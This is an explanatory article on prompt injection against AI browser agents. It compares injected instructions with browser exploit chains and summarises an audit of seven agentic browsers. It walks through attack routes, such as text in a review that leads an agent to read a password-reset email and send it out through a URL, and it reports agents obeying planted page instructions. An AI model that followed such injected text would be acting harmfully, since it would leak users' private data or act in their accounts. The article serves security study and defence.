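# Prompt injection against AI agents with browser and file access

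## How browsers contain hostile pages, and what AI agents are allowed to do

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes instructions into text that the model will read, and the model carries them out as if they came from the user. If the software is a chatbot that can only produce text, the damage is mostly limited to a bad answer. A browser agent can do more harm because it is a language model built into or attached to a browser, where it reads pages and can click, type and navigate for its user, often in accounts where the user is already signed in. Some agents can also open files or run commands on the user's computer. Hijacking means getting such an agent to pursue an attacker's goal with the permissions its user gave it.

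Attackers have long tried to get at strangers' email and files through the browser. This used to take skill, because browser makers have spent decades putting barriers between a hostile page and everything else on the computer. How useful an injected instruction is to an attacker depends on what those barriers stop and what the agent is allowed to do beyond them.

### The same-origin policy

A person may have a bank's site open in one tab and an attacker's page in the next. Both pages contain scripts, programs that the browser runs automatically when a page loads. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) name two protections that make this safe. A sandbox isolates pages from the user's device, and the same-origin policy isolates sites from each other.

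An origin consists of three parts of a web address: the scheme (http or https), the host name, and the port, a number that picks out one service on the server. Most addresses leave the port out because each scheme has a default, 80 for http and 443 for https. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write the origin of a page *w* as

o(w) = (scheme(w), host(w), port(w))

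and treat the policy as a test of equality. When a script on page *k* asks for data belonging to page *s*, the browser allows it only if o(k) = o(s).

Suppose a bank serves its account page from the origin (https, bank.com, 443). A script on the bank's payments page may read the account page because the two pages have the same origin, which does not include the path. A script from (http, bank.com, 80) may not, although the host name is identical. *Same Origin Policy*, a page by the web standards body W3C, uses a similar pair as its example of refused access. A script on an attacker's site cannot read the account page either, because the host name differs. This remains true if the attacker's site displays the bank's page inside an iframe, a frame that shows one page within another.

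The details of the same-origin policy differ from one browser feature to another, as W3C concedes, and pages have always been free to load images and scripts from other origins. The policy also doesn't restrict what users do themselves. A user who copies an account number from one page and pastes it into another breaks no rule, as Wang and colleagues point out, because the policy covers transfers that software makes without the user's involvement. An agent that copies and pastes on a user's behalf does not fit clearly into either case.

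### Processes, messages and site isolation

A rule like this needs to be enforced by software that the attacker does not control. Modern browsers therefore split themselves into several operating-system processes. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, describes this split in Chromium, the open-source code underneath Chrome and many of its rivals. A renderer process displays a page and runs its scripts. The browser process, which has far more privileges, manages the user interface, handles files and networking, and passes messages between the other processes. A renderer doesn't need direct access to the disk, the network or the computer's devices, so Chrome can run it in a restricted sandbox, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*.

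When a page needs something from outside its renderer, the renderer sends a message to the browser process. For example, the renderer must request a cookie, the small piece of stored data that lets a site recognise a visitor who has already signed in. The browser process can check which site that renderer is showing before responding.

Until version 67, Chrome often put pages from different sites into one renderer process (an iframe usually shared a process with the page around it) and relied on that renderer alone to enforce the same-origin policy. An attacker who took over the renderer could therefore bypass the policy. Site isolation fixed this by running each website in its own process. The browser process now refuses a renderer's requests for other sites' cookies, stored data and saved passwords, and for permissions such as location that the user granted to other sites. Chromium's *Process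 Model and Site Isolation* also describes a filter that keeps HTML, XML and JSON from other sites out of a renderer, because those formats tend to carry private data. The filter still lets images and scripts through because ordinary pages need them.

Site isolation is incomplete. A "site" is the scheme plus the registered domain, ignoring subdomains and ports. A company's mail and shop subdomains are therefore two origins but one site, and they can share a process. Chromium isolates by site rather than by origin to avoid breaking older pages that talk to each other across subdomains. Phones get less protection than desktops. Chrome for Android isolates only some sites, chiefly those where users log in, and only on devices with at least about 2 GB of memory. Chrome for iOS has no site isolation because it runs on the WebKit engine, which does not support it.

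### Memory corruption and exploit chains

Much of Chrome is written in C++, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. A typical mistake is use-after-free, in which the program frees a block of memory but keeps a pointer to it and uses that pointer later. In the meantime, a hostile page's script can fill the block with data the attacker chose. The program then treats that data as its own, and if the data determines which instructions run next, the attacker controls the process. An attack that uses this kind of error is called a memory-corruption exploit.

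Chromium's *Memory safety* attributes around 70% of the project's serious security bugs to these errors, and half of those to use-after-free, based on 912 bugs since 2015. That analysis is old, and Chromium's *Quarterly Updates* (2026) describe how Chrome's engineers have since begun moving sensitive parts of the browser to Rust, a language designed to prevent most such mistakes. Lee and colleagues still put the average at about six newly disclosed memory-corruption vulnerabilities a month in Chrome between January 2023 and December 2025, and at least one every two months that let an attacker run code in a renderer.

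An attacker can sometimes get code running in a renderer, but on a desktop browser with site isolation, that code can do little by itself. The process holds only the attacker's own site, it cannot open the user's files, and the browser process denies its requests for the bank's cookies. To get further, the attacker needs a second vulnerability, perhaps in the browser process or the operating system's kernel, and an exploit for it that works from inside the renderer. This second step is a sandbox escape, and a sequence of exploits that each remove one barrier is an exploit chain. Lee and colleagues call the escape "notoriously difficult" in current browsers.

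Two is the usual number of exploits, and there are exceptions. A memory error in the browser process that a web page can trigger directly does the whole job alone, and a flaw in site isolation can give away another site's data without any escape. Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* rate all of these mainly by what the attacker ends up able to do:

| What the attacker achieves | Chromium's rating |
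|---|---|
| Runs code inside the sandbox | High |
| Fully circumvents the same-origin policy | High |
| Escapes the sandbox, given a renderer already under the attacker's control | High |
| Runs code outside the sandbox with a complete chain | Critical |
| Reads arbitrary local files from a web page | Critical |

Because Chromium's severity ratings depend on an attack's outcome, they can also be used to roughly gauge attacks that involve no memory corruption. Chromium aims to get fixes to all Chrome users in under 30 days for Critical bugs and under 60 for High ones.

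### How a browser agent works

Lee and colleagues give an everyday example using BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, meaning a browser with a built-in AI agent. The user has a news article open in one tab and Gmail in another, and types a request to email a summary of the article. The browser sends the request and content from the page to a language model, which typically runs on a company's servers. The model outputs one or more actions, such as clicking a button, typing into a field or going to an address. The browser performs them and sends the new state of the page back to the model, repeating the process until the email is sent.

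An agent may read a page through the DOM (document object model), the browser's internal tree of everything on the page, or through a screenshot. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found signs of both methods in the products they tested. The DOM can contain elements that never appear on the screen, so an agent that reads it may take in text that its user cannot see.

Agents also keep what Wang and colleagues call the interaction history, a step-by-step record of the user's instructions, what the agent observed and how it responded. The model needs this record to finish a task that runs over several pages. As a result, an account number the agent read on a bank's site can still be in the model's input ten minutes later, when the agent is looking at someone else's page.

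Developers of these products have tried to isolate the agent from hostile pages. Lee and colleagues examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven browser extensions, and found that all of them run the code that handles the user's prompts and communicates with the model in a different process from the renderers that display web pages. In principle, then, an attacker who takes over a renderer does not control the agent. But the model still has to receive the page's text for the agent to be useful.

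### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection exploits that requirement. An attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a page, email, calendar invite or file, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attack is called "indirect" to distinguish it from cases where the user types the hostile prompt. The usual reference, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner also cite, is *Not What You've Signed Up For*, a 2023 workshop paper by Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues. It covers applications that contain a language model, and appeared two years before OpenAI put an agent into its own browser.

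The attack works because the user's request and the page's text arrive in the same input. The model has to distinguish instructions to follow from material to process, and it sometimes gets this wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to post a short reply on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems with it. An attacker has written text in the problem report telling the agent to click a link. If the agent obeys, it drops the user's task for the attacker's. They compare the injected text to a "script" that runs on the agent.

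The attacker in that example needs only a GitHub account and permission to post. SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* lists the places where Google expects to find such text: malicious sites, third-party content in iframes, and user-contributed material on legitimate sites. SC Media (2026), a trade publication, reported on researchers who used calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. The harms Google names are unwanted financial transactions and the exfiltration of sensitive data, meaning its transfer to a place the attacker controls.

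### What each permission exposes

An agent's permissions limit the damage an attacker can do by hijacking it, and they differ a good deal between products. The table lists each permission separately, next to what a web page can do without an agent.

| Permission | What a hijacker can reach | What an ordinary page can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Read the current page | Whatever the signed-in user sees there, such as messages or balances; with some agents, also embedded frames and text the user has typed | Read its own content, but not frames from other origins |
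| Read other tabs | The contents of unrelated sites that happen to be open | Nothing; the same-origin policy forbids it |
| Act in logged-in sessions | Emails, purchases and changes of settings in the user's name | Send certain requests to other sites, but not operate their pages |
| Read local files | Documents, downloads, and any passwords or keys stored in files | Read files that the user picks for it |
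| Write files | Existing documents, which the hijacker can alter, and folders where other programs will later open what the hijacker leaves | Offer a download; change a file only with the user's consent |
| Run commands | Nearly everything the user's own account can do on the computer | Nothing, short of an exploit chain |
| Reach services on the same computer | Databases, development servers and other programs that accept local connections, sometimes without a password | Very little in Chrome unless the user agrees |

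The last row reflects a change from late 2025, when Chromium launched Chrome's Local Network Access permission. Public websites now need the user's consent before they contact the local network. This is meant to stop malicious pages from attacking devices such as routers and printers.

Permissions are more useful to an attacker in combination. The contents of a private page must leave the browser before an attacker can use them, but nearly any action can send them out. Lee and colleagues had an agent visit a web address they controlled with the stolen text appended, which recorded the text in the server's request log. An agent that can read pages and navigate can therefore leak data, even if it has no access to email and cannot fill in forms.

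The line between browser access and file access is also blurry. Browsers can open files on the disk through addresses that begin with "file". In the same demonstration, BrowserOS downloaded a paper and opened the saved copy this way, using only its ordinary ability to click and navigate. A product may therefore give its agent some access to files without offering anything its makers would call a file tool.

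### The main products in late 2026

Browser agents come in three forms. Some companies built a new browser around the agent, as the search company Perplexity did with Comet. Others added an assistant to an existing browser, as Google did with Gemini in Chrome, Microsoft with Copilot in Edge, and Brave and Firefox with their own assistants. The third form is an extension that the user installs. Anthropic, which makes no browser, offers Claude for Chrome this way, and smaller developers offer many more extensions. Sider, one of the extensions that Lee and colleagues studied, had six million users, although it mainly summarises tabs.

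Some of these assistants act on pages, while others only answer questions about what is on the screen. An update can move a product from one group to the other, so any list of what an agent may do needs a date. Gemini in Chrome could not type into a page when Roesner and Kohlbrenner began their tests, but it gained that ability in late January 2026, when Google introduced a mode called auto browse.

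The biggest change of 2026 was the end of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. OpenAI introduced Atlas on October 21, 2025 (*Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*) and later set August 9, 2026 as the day it would stop working (*Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*). A later notice, *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, confirms that the company has retired it. By OpenAI's dates, Atlas lasted a little over nine and a half months, not the 20 months SC Media reported.

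Its functions moved to OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app and to an extension and sidebar for Chrome. Android Authority (2026) reported that the app's built-in browser has multiple tabs, a password manager and autofill, and that a separate mode can use a browser running in the cloud. According to tbreak, a small technology site, the app also contains OpenAI's Codex coding tools and can work across the user's files and other applications.

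Security researchers tested Atlas heavily, but nobody can install it now, and its successor may be more or less vulnerable than those tests suggest. At launch, OpenAI stated that the Atlas agent could not run code in the browser, download files or access the computer's file system. OpenAI advertises support for downloads as one of the replacement's improvements.

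## Why an injected instruction can do the work of an exploit chain

Suppose an attacker wants the password-reset emails in a stranger's webmail. The stranger is signed in on an up-to-date desktop browser with site isolation, and the attacker can put content on the web but has no foothold on the computer. The attacker can reach the mailbox with an exploit chain that breaks the browser's security. If the browser has an agent in it, the attacker may be able to reach the mailbox with a paragraph of text instead of a browser exploit.

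### Two routes to the same mailbox

| Step | Exploit chain | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker builds a page with a hostile script, and the victim opens it | The attacker leaves text in a product review, and the victim asks the agent to compare reviews |
| 2 | The script triggers a memory error and runs the attacker's code in the renderer | The agent reads the review, and the model takes the text for part of its task |
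| 3 | A second exploit escapes the sandbox, because the renderer holds only the attacker's own site | The agent opens the webmail in another tab, where the victim has already signed in |
| 4 | The code takes the mail site's cookies, or reads files from the disk | The agent reads the reset email |
| 5 | The code sends what it found to the attacker's server | The agent visits an address on the attacker's server that contains the reset code |

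Site isolation and the sandbox keep working throughout the injection. The same-origin policy is not broken either, since no script reads another site's data. The agent can read the mail because the user gave it access to signed-in pages, and it can send the code because it can visit any address.

Nathan Parker of Google writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) that an unrestricted agent under an attacker's control creates "what is effectively a Site Isolation bypass". Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that once an agent can read across origins, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against injection. An attacker who can get the model to follow an injected instruction then doesn't need to defeat the sandbox.

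### The lethal trifecta

Only some agents are open to this. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, it takes in content that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate with the outside. Willison also coined the term "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

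A browser agent meets all three conditions in ordinary use. Its signed-in accounts hold the private data, anyone can publish on the web, and visiting a page sends a request to whoever runs the site. An email account alone meets two of the conditions, since it holds private messages and accepts text from strangers.

The trifecta describes only data theft, but an agent that can place orders or delete files can harm its user without sending any data out. For browser agents, it makes sense to widen the last condition to the ability to send data or take actions.

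Removing any one condition stops the theft. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks since 2023, and writes that the vendors usually fixed them by closing the route through which data could leave. After such a fix, the model would still follow a stranger's instructions but would have nowhere to send the results. This works for a chatbot that can do without loading outside images, but it's much harder for a browser agent, which has to visit web addresses to function.

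### The agent as a confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. The deputy is a program with legitimate authority, and someone without that authority tricks the program into using it on their behalf. The attacker doesn't need to obtain the victim's password or cookies, because the agent can already use them.

Cross-site request forgery is an older attack that also misuses the browser's authority. An attacker's page makes the victim's browser send a request to the victim's bank, and the browser attaches the bank's cookie, so the request appears to come from the customer. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026), the security firm Trail of Bits considers some agent hijackings functionally identical to this attack, because agentic browsers automatically reuse the user's cookies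 for requests the agent makes.

If anything, a hijacked agent is more useful to an attacker than a browser tricked into sending a forged request. The same-origin policy keeps the attacker's page from reading the bank's reply to a forged request, but a hijacked agent can read it. Websites also block forged requests by putting an unpredictable token in their forms and rejecting submissions that lack it. This does little against an agent, which loads the real form, including the token, and submits it as the user would.

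The standard fix for a confused deputy is to track who requested each action and check that person's authority. Willison explains that a language model cannot do this reliably because it receives the user's words and the attacker's in the same input.

### Trail of Bits' threat model

Trail of Bits used this idea to identify dangerous data paths in an agentic browser. Its threat model has four trust zones. The chat context is the agent's working memory on the user's machine, including the conversation so far. The third-party servers run the language model. The browsing origins are the websites the user visits, each a separate zone with its own private data. The external network is everything else, including the attacker's pages and documents.

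Each tool an agent has, such as fetching a page or filling in a form, moves data between zones. Trail of Bits sorts the harmful movements into four classes of violation:

| Violation | Movement of data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat context | The agent reads a hostile page or PDF |
| CTX_IN | From a browsing origin into the chat context | The agent reads the user's account page |
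| REV_CTX_IN | From the chat context into a browsing origin | The agent logs the user in to an account that the attacker controls |
| CTX_OUT | From the chat context to the external network | The agent requests an address that contains private data |

An injection alone can make an agent give false answers, but stealing data from another site takes three violations in sequence. In one test, Trail of Bits placed instructions in a public text snippet on GitHub and asked the agent to summarise the snippet (INJECTION). The agent instead loaded a different site, where the user was logged in, and read the user's name from the page (CTX_IN). It then tried to open a web address that put the name in front of Wikipedia's domain (CTX_OUT).

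The leak works even though no such Wikipedia address exists, because a browser has to look up the host name in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses, before it can load a page. If that lookup is unencrypted, someone able to watch the traffic can read the name. A rule allowing the agent to contact only trusted domains would not have stopped this leak, since Wikipedia is likely to be on the list.

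Trail of Bits reports finding such flaws in several agentic browsers but doesn't name the browsers because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. Outsiders therefore can't check which products had the flaws or whether they still do.

### Design choices or bugs

In *PleaseFix*, Michael Bargury (2026) blames the products' makers, writing, "These are design choices, not vulnerabilities." As examples, he says that Atlas broke the same-origin policy, Comet opens up the user's file system, and Gemini and Edge give access to services on the user's own computer. *PleaseFix* is the abstract of a conference talk, and Bargury co-founded Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, so his list should be read as a claim until the tests are published.

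Programmers can fix a use-after-free error without taking anything away from users. But access to files or signed-in accounts is a feature that some users chose the product for, and a maker can only remove the exposure it creates by removing or restricting that feature.

Bargury is right about the permissions, but his claim goes too far if it covers everything that happens in a hijacking, because no company intends its model to follow instructions in a product review. The code around the model can also have ordinary bugs. In *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) found that web content could hijack Browser Use, an open-source agent, and that an attacker could get around its check on which domains it may visit. The faulty check is a conventional software flaw and can be fixed like one. In his own abstract, Bargury promises details of vulnerabilities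 that let his team bypass the limits some vendors had set.

### Objections to the replacement claim

There are good reasons to doubt the strong version of the argument, that injection replaces memory corruption and attackers who once needed an exploit chain no longer do. Some of these objections have better answers than others.

Injection is unreliable, to begin with. A language model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so text that hijacks an agent once can fail the next time. The usual answer is volume. A comment on a popular page costs almost nothing to leave up, and many agents may read it. If each reading has a 1% chance of success and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* readings is

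1 − 0.99ⁿ

which passes 95% at about 300 readings. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks for a similar reason: an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. But the readings may not be independent. A filter that recognises the text will stop it everywhere, and an attacker who is after one particular person may get only a few attempts. Volume therefore helps a thief who will take anyone's data much more than a spy with a single target. (How often injections succeed in tests is a matter for the controlled experiments.)

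The attacker usually also has to wait for the user to give the agent a task, whereas a browser exploit can start working as soon as a page loads. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* show how much depending on the user can matter. In March 2025, they offered up to $250,000 for a sandbox escape, but only $5,000 to $10,000 for one that needed one or two ordinary user actions.

Still, people install agents to give them tasks, and a routine task may be enough for an injection to work. In another Trail of Bits test, the attacker sent the victim a direct message on Instagram. When the victim asked for a summary of the latest message, the agent read it and leaked contact names or parts of other messages. The victim never visited a page belonging to the attacker. However, a browser exploit can also reach people who never use an agent, which injection cannot do.

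A more serious limit is that a hijacked agent can only do what its permissions allow. If the product can only summarise the current page, an injected instruction can't make it open the user's mailbox. Code that has escaped the sandbox has far fewer restrictions and can keep running after the user closes the browser. The limit matters less when the product gives the agent full use of the browser, because many attackers want messages or money, and such an agent can already reach both.

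An injected instruction is least able to replace an exploit chain when the attacker needs to run arbitrary code. A complete exploit chain ends with the attacker's own program running on the victim's computer. An injection can achieve this only if the agent can run commands or write a file where another program will run it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that Claude for Chrome can insert scripts into web pages, which lets it run code inside a site but not on the computer itself. Desktop apps that combine a browser agent with coding tools come closer to what a complete chain achieves.

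So injection is a plausible substitute for an exploit chain when the attacker wants data or actions from websites and the victim uses a capable agent, but a poor one when the goal is to take over computers in general. An attacker could also combine the two. Trail of Bits warns that many agentic browsers run versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security patches, which can leave them open to exploits for flaws that Chrome has already fixed.

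### What Google pays for each

Google buys both kinds of flaw from outside researchers, so their prices can be roughly compared. The browser figures come from Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (2026) and, for the rates Google introduced in October, its *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026). Parker gives the reward for Chrome's agent. SecurityWeek lists the top reward for flaws in Google's other AI products that let an attacker change a victim's account or data.

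| What the researcher demonstrates | Google's maximum reward | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| A full exploit chain into Chrome's browser process | $250,000, plus up to $250,128 for defeating MiraclePtr, a defence against use-after-free | Spring 2026 |
| A controlled memory write in the browser, network or GPU process, starting from web content | $20,000 | October 2026 |
| A high-impact sandbox escape that involves no memory error | $20,000 | October 2026 |
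| A memory write or use-after-free in the renderer | $8,000 | October 2026 |
| A breach of the security boundaries around Chrome's agent | $20,000 | December 2025 |
| An attack on a flagship AI product that changes a victim's account or data | $20,000 | 2025 |

Android Authority's *Google will pay you $1.5M if you can hack Pixel's Titan M2* (2026) gives a higher maximum reward for the AI products, $30,000.

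On these figures, a full chain is worth about twelve times as much as a breach of Chrome's agent, partly because a full chain achieves more. The closest match in outcome is a site isolation bypass, which gives an attacker other sites' data without control of the computer. Google's rewards for these two are fairly close: up to $30,000 for a site isolation bypass under its March 2025 rules, and $20,000 for a breach of the agent's boundaries that December.

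Researchers can also receive much less than the maximum reward. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes a hacking event for AI products in Tokyo that drew more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000, or about $5,700 per report. Some of those reports may not have involved injection.

Bounties are an imperfect guide to attackers' costs. They show what a company will pay to learn about a flaw. Google pays for breaches of the boundaries it built around the agent, which are harder to achieve than getting the model to follow one bad instruction. Other companies may set their prices quite differently.

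### AI and the supply of memory bugs

The claim that an injected instruction can replace an exploit chain assumes that exploit chains are scarce and expensive. AI is changing that. In early 2026 Google built a system of AI agents to search Chrome's code for vulnerabilities. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports 1,072 security fixes in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. The year's total had passed 1,800 by late July, according to SecurityWeek. Google (2026) counted another 327 fixes in Chrome 152, and Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists 230 for Chrome 153.

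One of the flaws had been in the code for more than 13 years. It let an attacker who controlled a renderer trick the browser process into reading local files. Conventional browser code can therefore be a confused deputy, just as an agent can.

Outside researchers have the same kind of tools. By March 2026, Google had already received more Chrome bug reports that year than in all of 2025. It responded that spring by cutting the base reward for a memory bug to $500. SecurityWeek reported that researchers complained some rewards were a tenth of what they had been. Google also stopped paying extra for running code in a renderer, which it said AI had made "almost routine". A year earlier, demonstrating this could earn up to $55,000. In October, Google partly reversed the cut by raising the base reward to $2,000.

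Individual payments also fell. Google paid $25,000 for a critical use-after-free that a researcher reported in March 2026, and $2,500 for another reported in August. The bugs were in different components, so we can't attribute the whole tenfold drop to the new rates.

The bonus for a complete chain stayed at $250,000 while rewards for its parts fell. This suggests that joining the parts into a working chain is still hard, though evidently people can do it. Google capped full-chain bonuses at four under the spring rules and had awarded all four by October 16, according to OKDIARIO's *Hasta 20.000 dólares por un solo error* (2026). Some of these may have been the $200,000 bonuses for chains that needed MojoJS, an option the researcher has to switch on.

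Whether this helps attackers depends on how quickly bugs are fixed. Once Google fixes a bug, attackers can no longer use it against an updated browser. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate submissions as in 2023, which suggests that people with AI tools often find the same flaws, so one fix blocks everyone who found the same flaw. But Chromium is open source, so attackers can study a fix in the public code before it reaches users, typically weeks later. Google is testing two security releases a week to shorten that gap. Agentic browsers that take months to adopt Chromium's patches leave their users exposed for that whole time.

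If AI makes working exploits cheaper, attackers have less reason to switch to injection. They still use exploits. Daily Security Review's *Chrome 149 Patches 28 Flaws, Including 12 Use-After-Free Bugs* (2026) counted five zero-days in Chrome by mid-June, and Google confirmed that attackers had used at least one of them before a fix was available.

### What evidence would settle the question

Threat models and price lists cannot prove that attackers are replacing exploit chains with injected instructions, because that is a claim about what attackers do. The best support would come from investigations of real thefts in which an intruder took data from several sites through an agent without using an exploit. Attacks on browser memory bugs would also have to decline by more than faster patching could explain. High success rates for prompt injection against current products would be weaker support,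 because they would only show that attackers could switch.

The claim that an injected instruction can replace an exploit chain would be weaker if attackers kept using exploit chains against people who use capable agents. It would also be weaker if agents with useful permissions held up for a long time against adaptive attacks, which are revised to beat a specific defence. In April, Google (2026) described the extent to which malicious actors really use indirect prompt injection as a "fundamental question", and began looking for planted instructions on the public web.

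More detailed evidence about individual flaws should arrive in early 2027. Google plans to publish reports that earn $10,000 or more from its main reward programme, starting with those submitted on December 1, 2026. If any describe agent hijackings, outsiders will be able to see how much work each attack took and what the user had to do for it to succeed.

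## What an audit of seven browsers found

An injected instruction can replace an exploit chain only if the product lets its agent read and act across sites. In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner, computer scientists at the University of Washington, tested seven products to see how much of this each one allowed. They assumed that attackers can sometimes get an agent to follow injected text, and looked at what the browser would still prevent.

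Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Atlas, Comet, Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome, Copilot in Edge, Brave's assistant Leo and Firefox's AI mode, which connects to a chatbot of the user's choice. They tested Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, in which the agent operates pages itself. They left out Safari because it could only summarise pages. They also left out some agents built mainly to automate web tasks, because people don't use those agents alongside their own browsing.

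### The test pages

The test pages described the animals a fictional Alice likes, with a different animal in each place an agent might look. The main page mentioned cats, a frame embedded in it mentioned horses, and a second tab mentioned koalas. Another page mentioned donkeys in a hidden element, and either pigs or cows depending on whether the browser sent a particular cookie.

The researchers then asked each agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame, and if it included pigs, the agent had seen the page as a signed-in user would. They ran the frame test with the frame on the same domain as the main page and again with it on a different domain, to see whether the origin mattered. They also used separate pages with a text box and a password box to test whether agents could read what the user had typed and type something themselves.

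An agent's responses can vary, so Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded a "yes" if the agent did something even once. Before recording a "no", they repeated the attempt at least three times, each in a new chat.

### What the agents could read and do

| Product | Frames from other origins | Tabs from other origins | Hidden elements | What the user has typed | Types when the user asks | Recalls past chats across tabs |
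|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No | No |
| Atlas | No | Through chat memory | Yes | Visible text | After switching to Agent Mode | Yes |
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Visible text and passwords | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | No | Visible text | Yes, with auto browse | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Visible text and passwords | Yes | No |
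| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI mode | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | No | Visible text | Yes, except passwords | Yes |

None of the products applied the same-origin policy to frames. Four (counting Atlas in Agent Mode) read embedded frames from any origin, and the rest ignored all frames, even those from the page's own origin. Comet, however, could read a second tab only if it had the same origin.

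Every agent saw pages as the signed-in user saw them, although Atlas in Agent Mode did so only in its "logged in" setting. An agent that reads a frame or a tab may therefore read private data.

Gemini's result is surprising because Parker had written in December that Chrome would hide frames from the model if their origins were irrelevant to the task. But he also wrote that Google had started with a simpler version that tracked only the origins where the agent may both read and act. That may explain why Gemini read the frames.

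Two agents, Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode, could read a password that the browser displayed as dots. They evidently took it from the DOM, since a screenshot would show only the dots. Claude for Chrome could also run scripts in a page and in frames from other origins, because it is an extension with permission to access content on every domain. The researchers confirmed that the scripts ran by having it change the background colour.

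Copilot was the only agent that could freely read tabs from other origins, but it could not type or click. An injected instruction might have made Copilot read a good deal of private text, but it could not have made Copilot enter that text into an attacker's form.

The researchers also tried a very simple injection, a page with instructions telling agents to fill in its two boxes. They asked each agent to take whatever actions the page specified. Atlas filled in the boxes in Agent Mode. Claude, Comet and Gemini refused, and one agent replied that it could not follow instructions "embedded in web content". This was a weak test of injection, since an agent that filled in the boxes was arguably doing what its user had asked.

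### Cross-origin data theft

Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe three attacks that these permissions make possible. In the first, an attacker's page contains a form and a frame that displays a page from another site. When the user asks the agent to summarise the attacker's page, the agent reads the frame along with an injected instruction to include the frame's content in the summary and enter the summary into the form. The form then automatically sends the summary to the attacker's server.

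This version works only if the other site allows pages from elsewhere to display it in a frame and the browser sends that site's cookies when the frame loads. Roesner and Kohlbrenner concede that frames from other sites rarely contain secrets on the modern web, because of restrictions on both.

In the more worrying reverse case, a malicious advert in a frame on a page the user trusts, such as a webmail site, could steal data from the page around it. Many sites show adverts from other companies, so the attacker would not need to lure anyone to a malicious site. If an agent can read several tabs at once, the theft could also work between tabs and include text the user has typed but not yet sent.

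The researchers used what they call a "simplified" injection to carry out the attack in both directions on Atlas in Agent Mode. They used their own pages and no real personal data. For Gemini with auto browse, Claude for Chrome and Comet, they confirmed only that the agent could read the frame and type into a page, which are preconditions for the attack. They did not find an injection that worked on these three.

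### Action forgery

The second attack uses the agent to change something on another site. An injected instruction might direct it to fill in and submit a form in another frame or on a different site, where the user is signed in. The same four products had the preconditions for this attack.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried part of this on Claude for Chrome. Claude followed instructions in a frame and ran a script that added a line of text to the surrounding page, which came from a different origin. Claude asked the user for confirmation first, and the user agreed. The test showed that Claude could follow instructions from one origin to change a page from another, but not that an attacker could make it do so without the user's agreement.

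### Memory poisoning

The third attack relies on agents that retain what they have read. Near the end of the tests, the researchers asked Comet about Alice, and it listed seven animals from earlier pages and conversations. If one of those pages had been malicious and had falsely listed monkeys among Alice's favourites, Comet might have included them too. Atlas and Gemini also combined information from different sites.

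A false bank phone number would do more harm. Suppose a user visits a fake copy of their bank's site, and the agent recognises it as fake. Weeks later the user asks for the bank's number, and the agent gives the fake site's number from memory without recalling its source. This needs no injected instruction, since the agent is only repeating a false statement.

In a second example from the University of Washington, unlike the first, a Reddit page contains an instruction for the agent to post the user's bank number on its next visit to the site. The agent might ignore the instruction at first but follow it later if its memory no longer records who wrote it.

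Nobody carried out either version in the audit. The evidence is that some agents mixed information from different sites, and that Atlas was bad at remembering which page was which. When the researchers labelled two tabs and asked Atlas about them, its answers sometimes included material from pages they had visited earlier.

### What the tests could not show

The audit recorded what agents did, but often did not show why. When an agent fails to read a frame, it may never have received the frame's content, or its model may have refused to use it. The difference matters because an attacker might be able to overcome a refusal by rewording the prompt, but no wording can make an agent repeat text it never received.

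Firefox is the clearest case. Its agent received page content only when the user clicked a button to summarise the page, and the browser then displayed the exact text it was sending, which left out the frames. Copilot did not appear to detect frames at all, which suggests that it never received them either, but the researchers could not see its input. The results for Atlas without Agent Mode are harder to interpret, because its summaries sometimes included a frame's content in early trials but never did in the official tests. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suspect a restriction in the model, though OpenAI could also have changed the product between the trials and the tests.

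The "no" entries are weaker evidence than the "yes" entries. If an agent does something with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that four independent attempts all miss it is

(1 − p)⁴

For a behaviour that occurs one time in five, this is about 41%. The "yes" entries don't show how often a behaviour occurs. Wang and colleagues later built a benchmark to study this, and report that agentic browsers frequently break the same-origin policy even when nobody is attacking them.

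The refusals also don't show how well Claude, Comet and Gemini would resist a skilled attacker, because Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not try to develop sophisticated injections. They warn that a better one might work.

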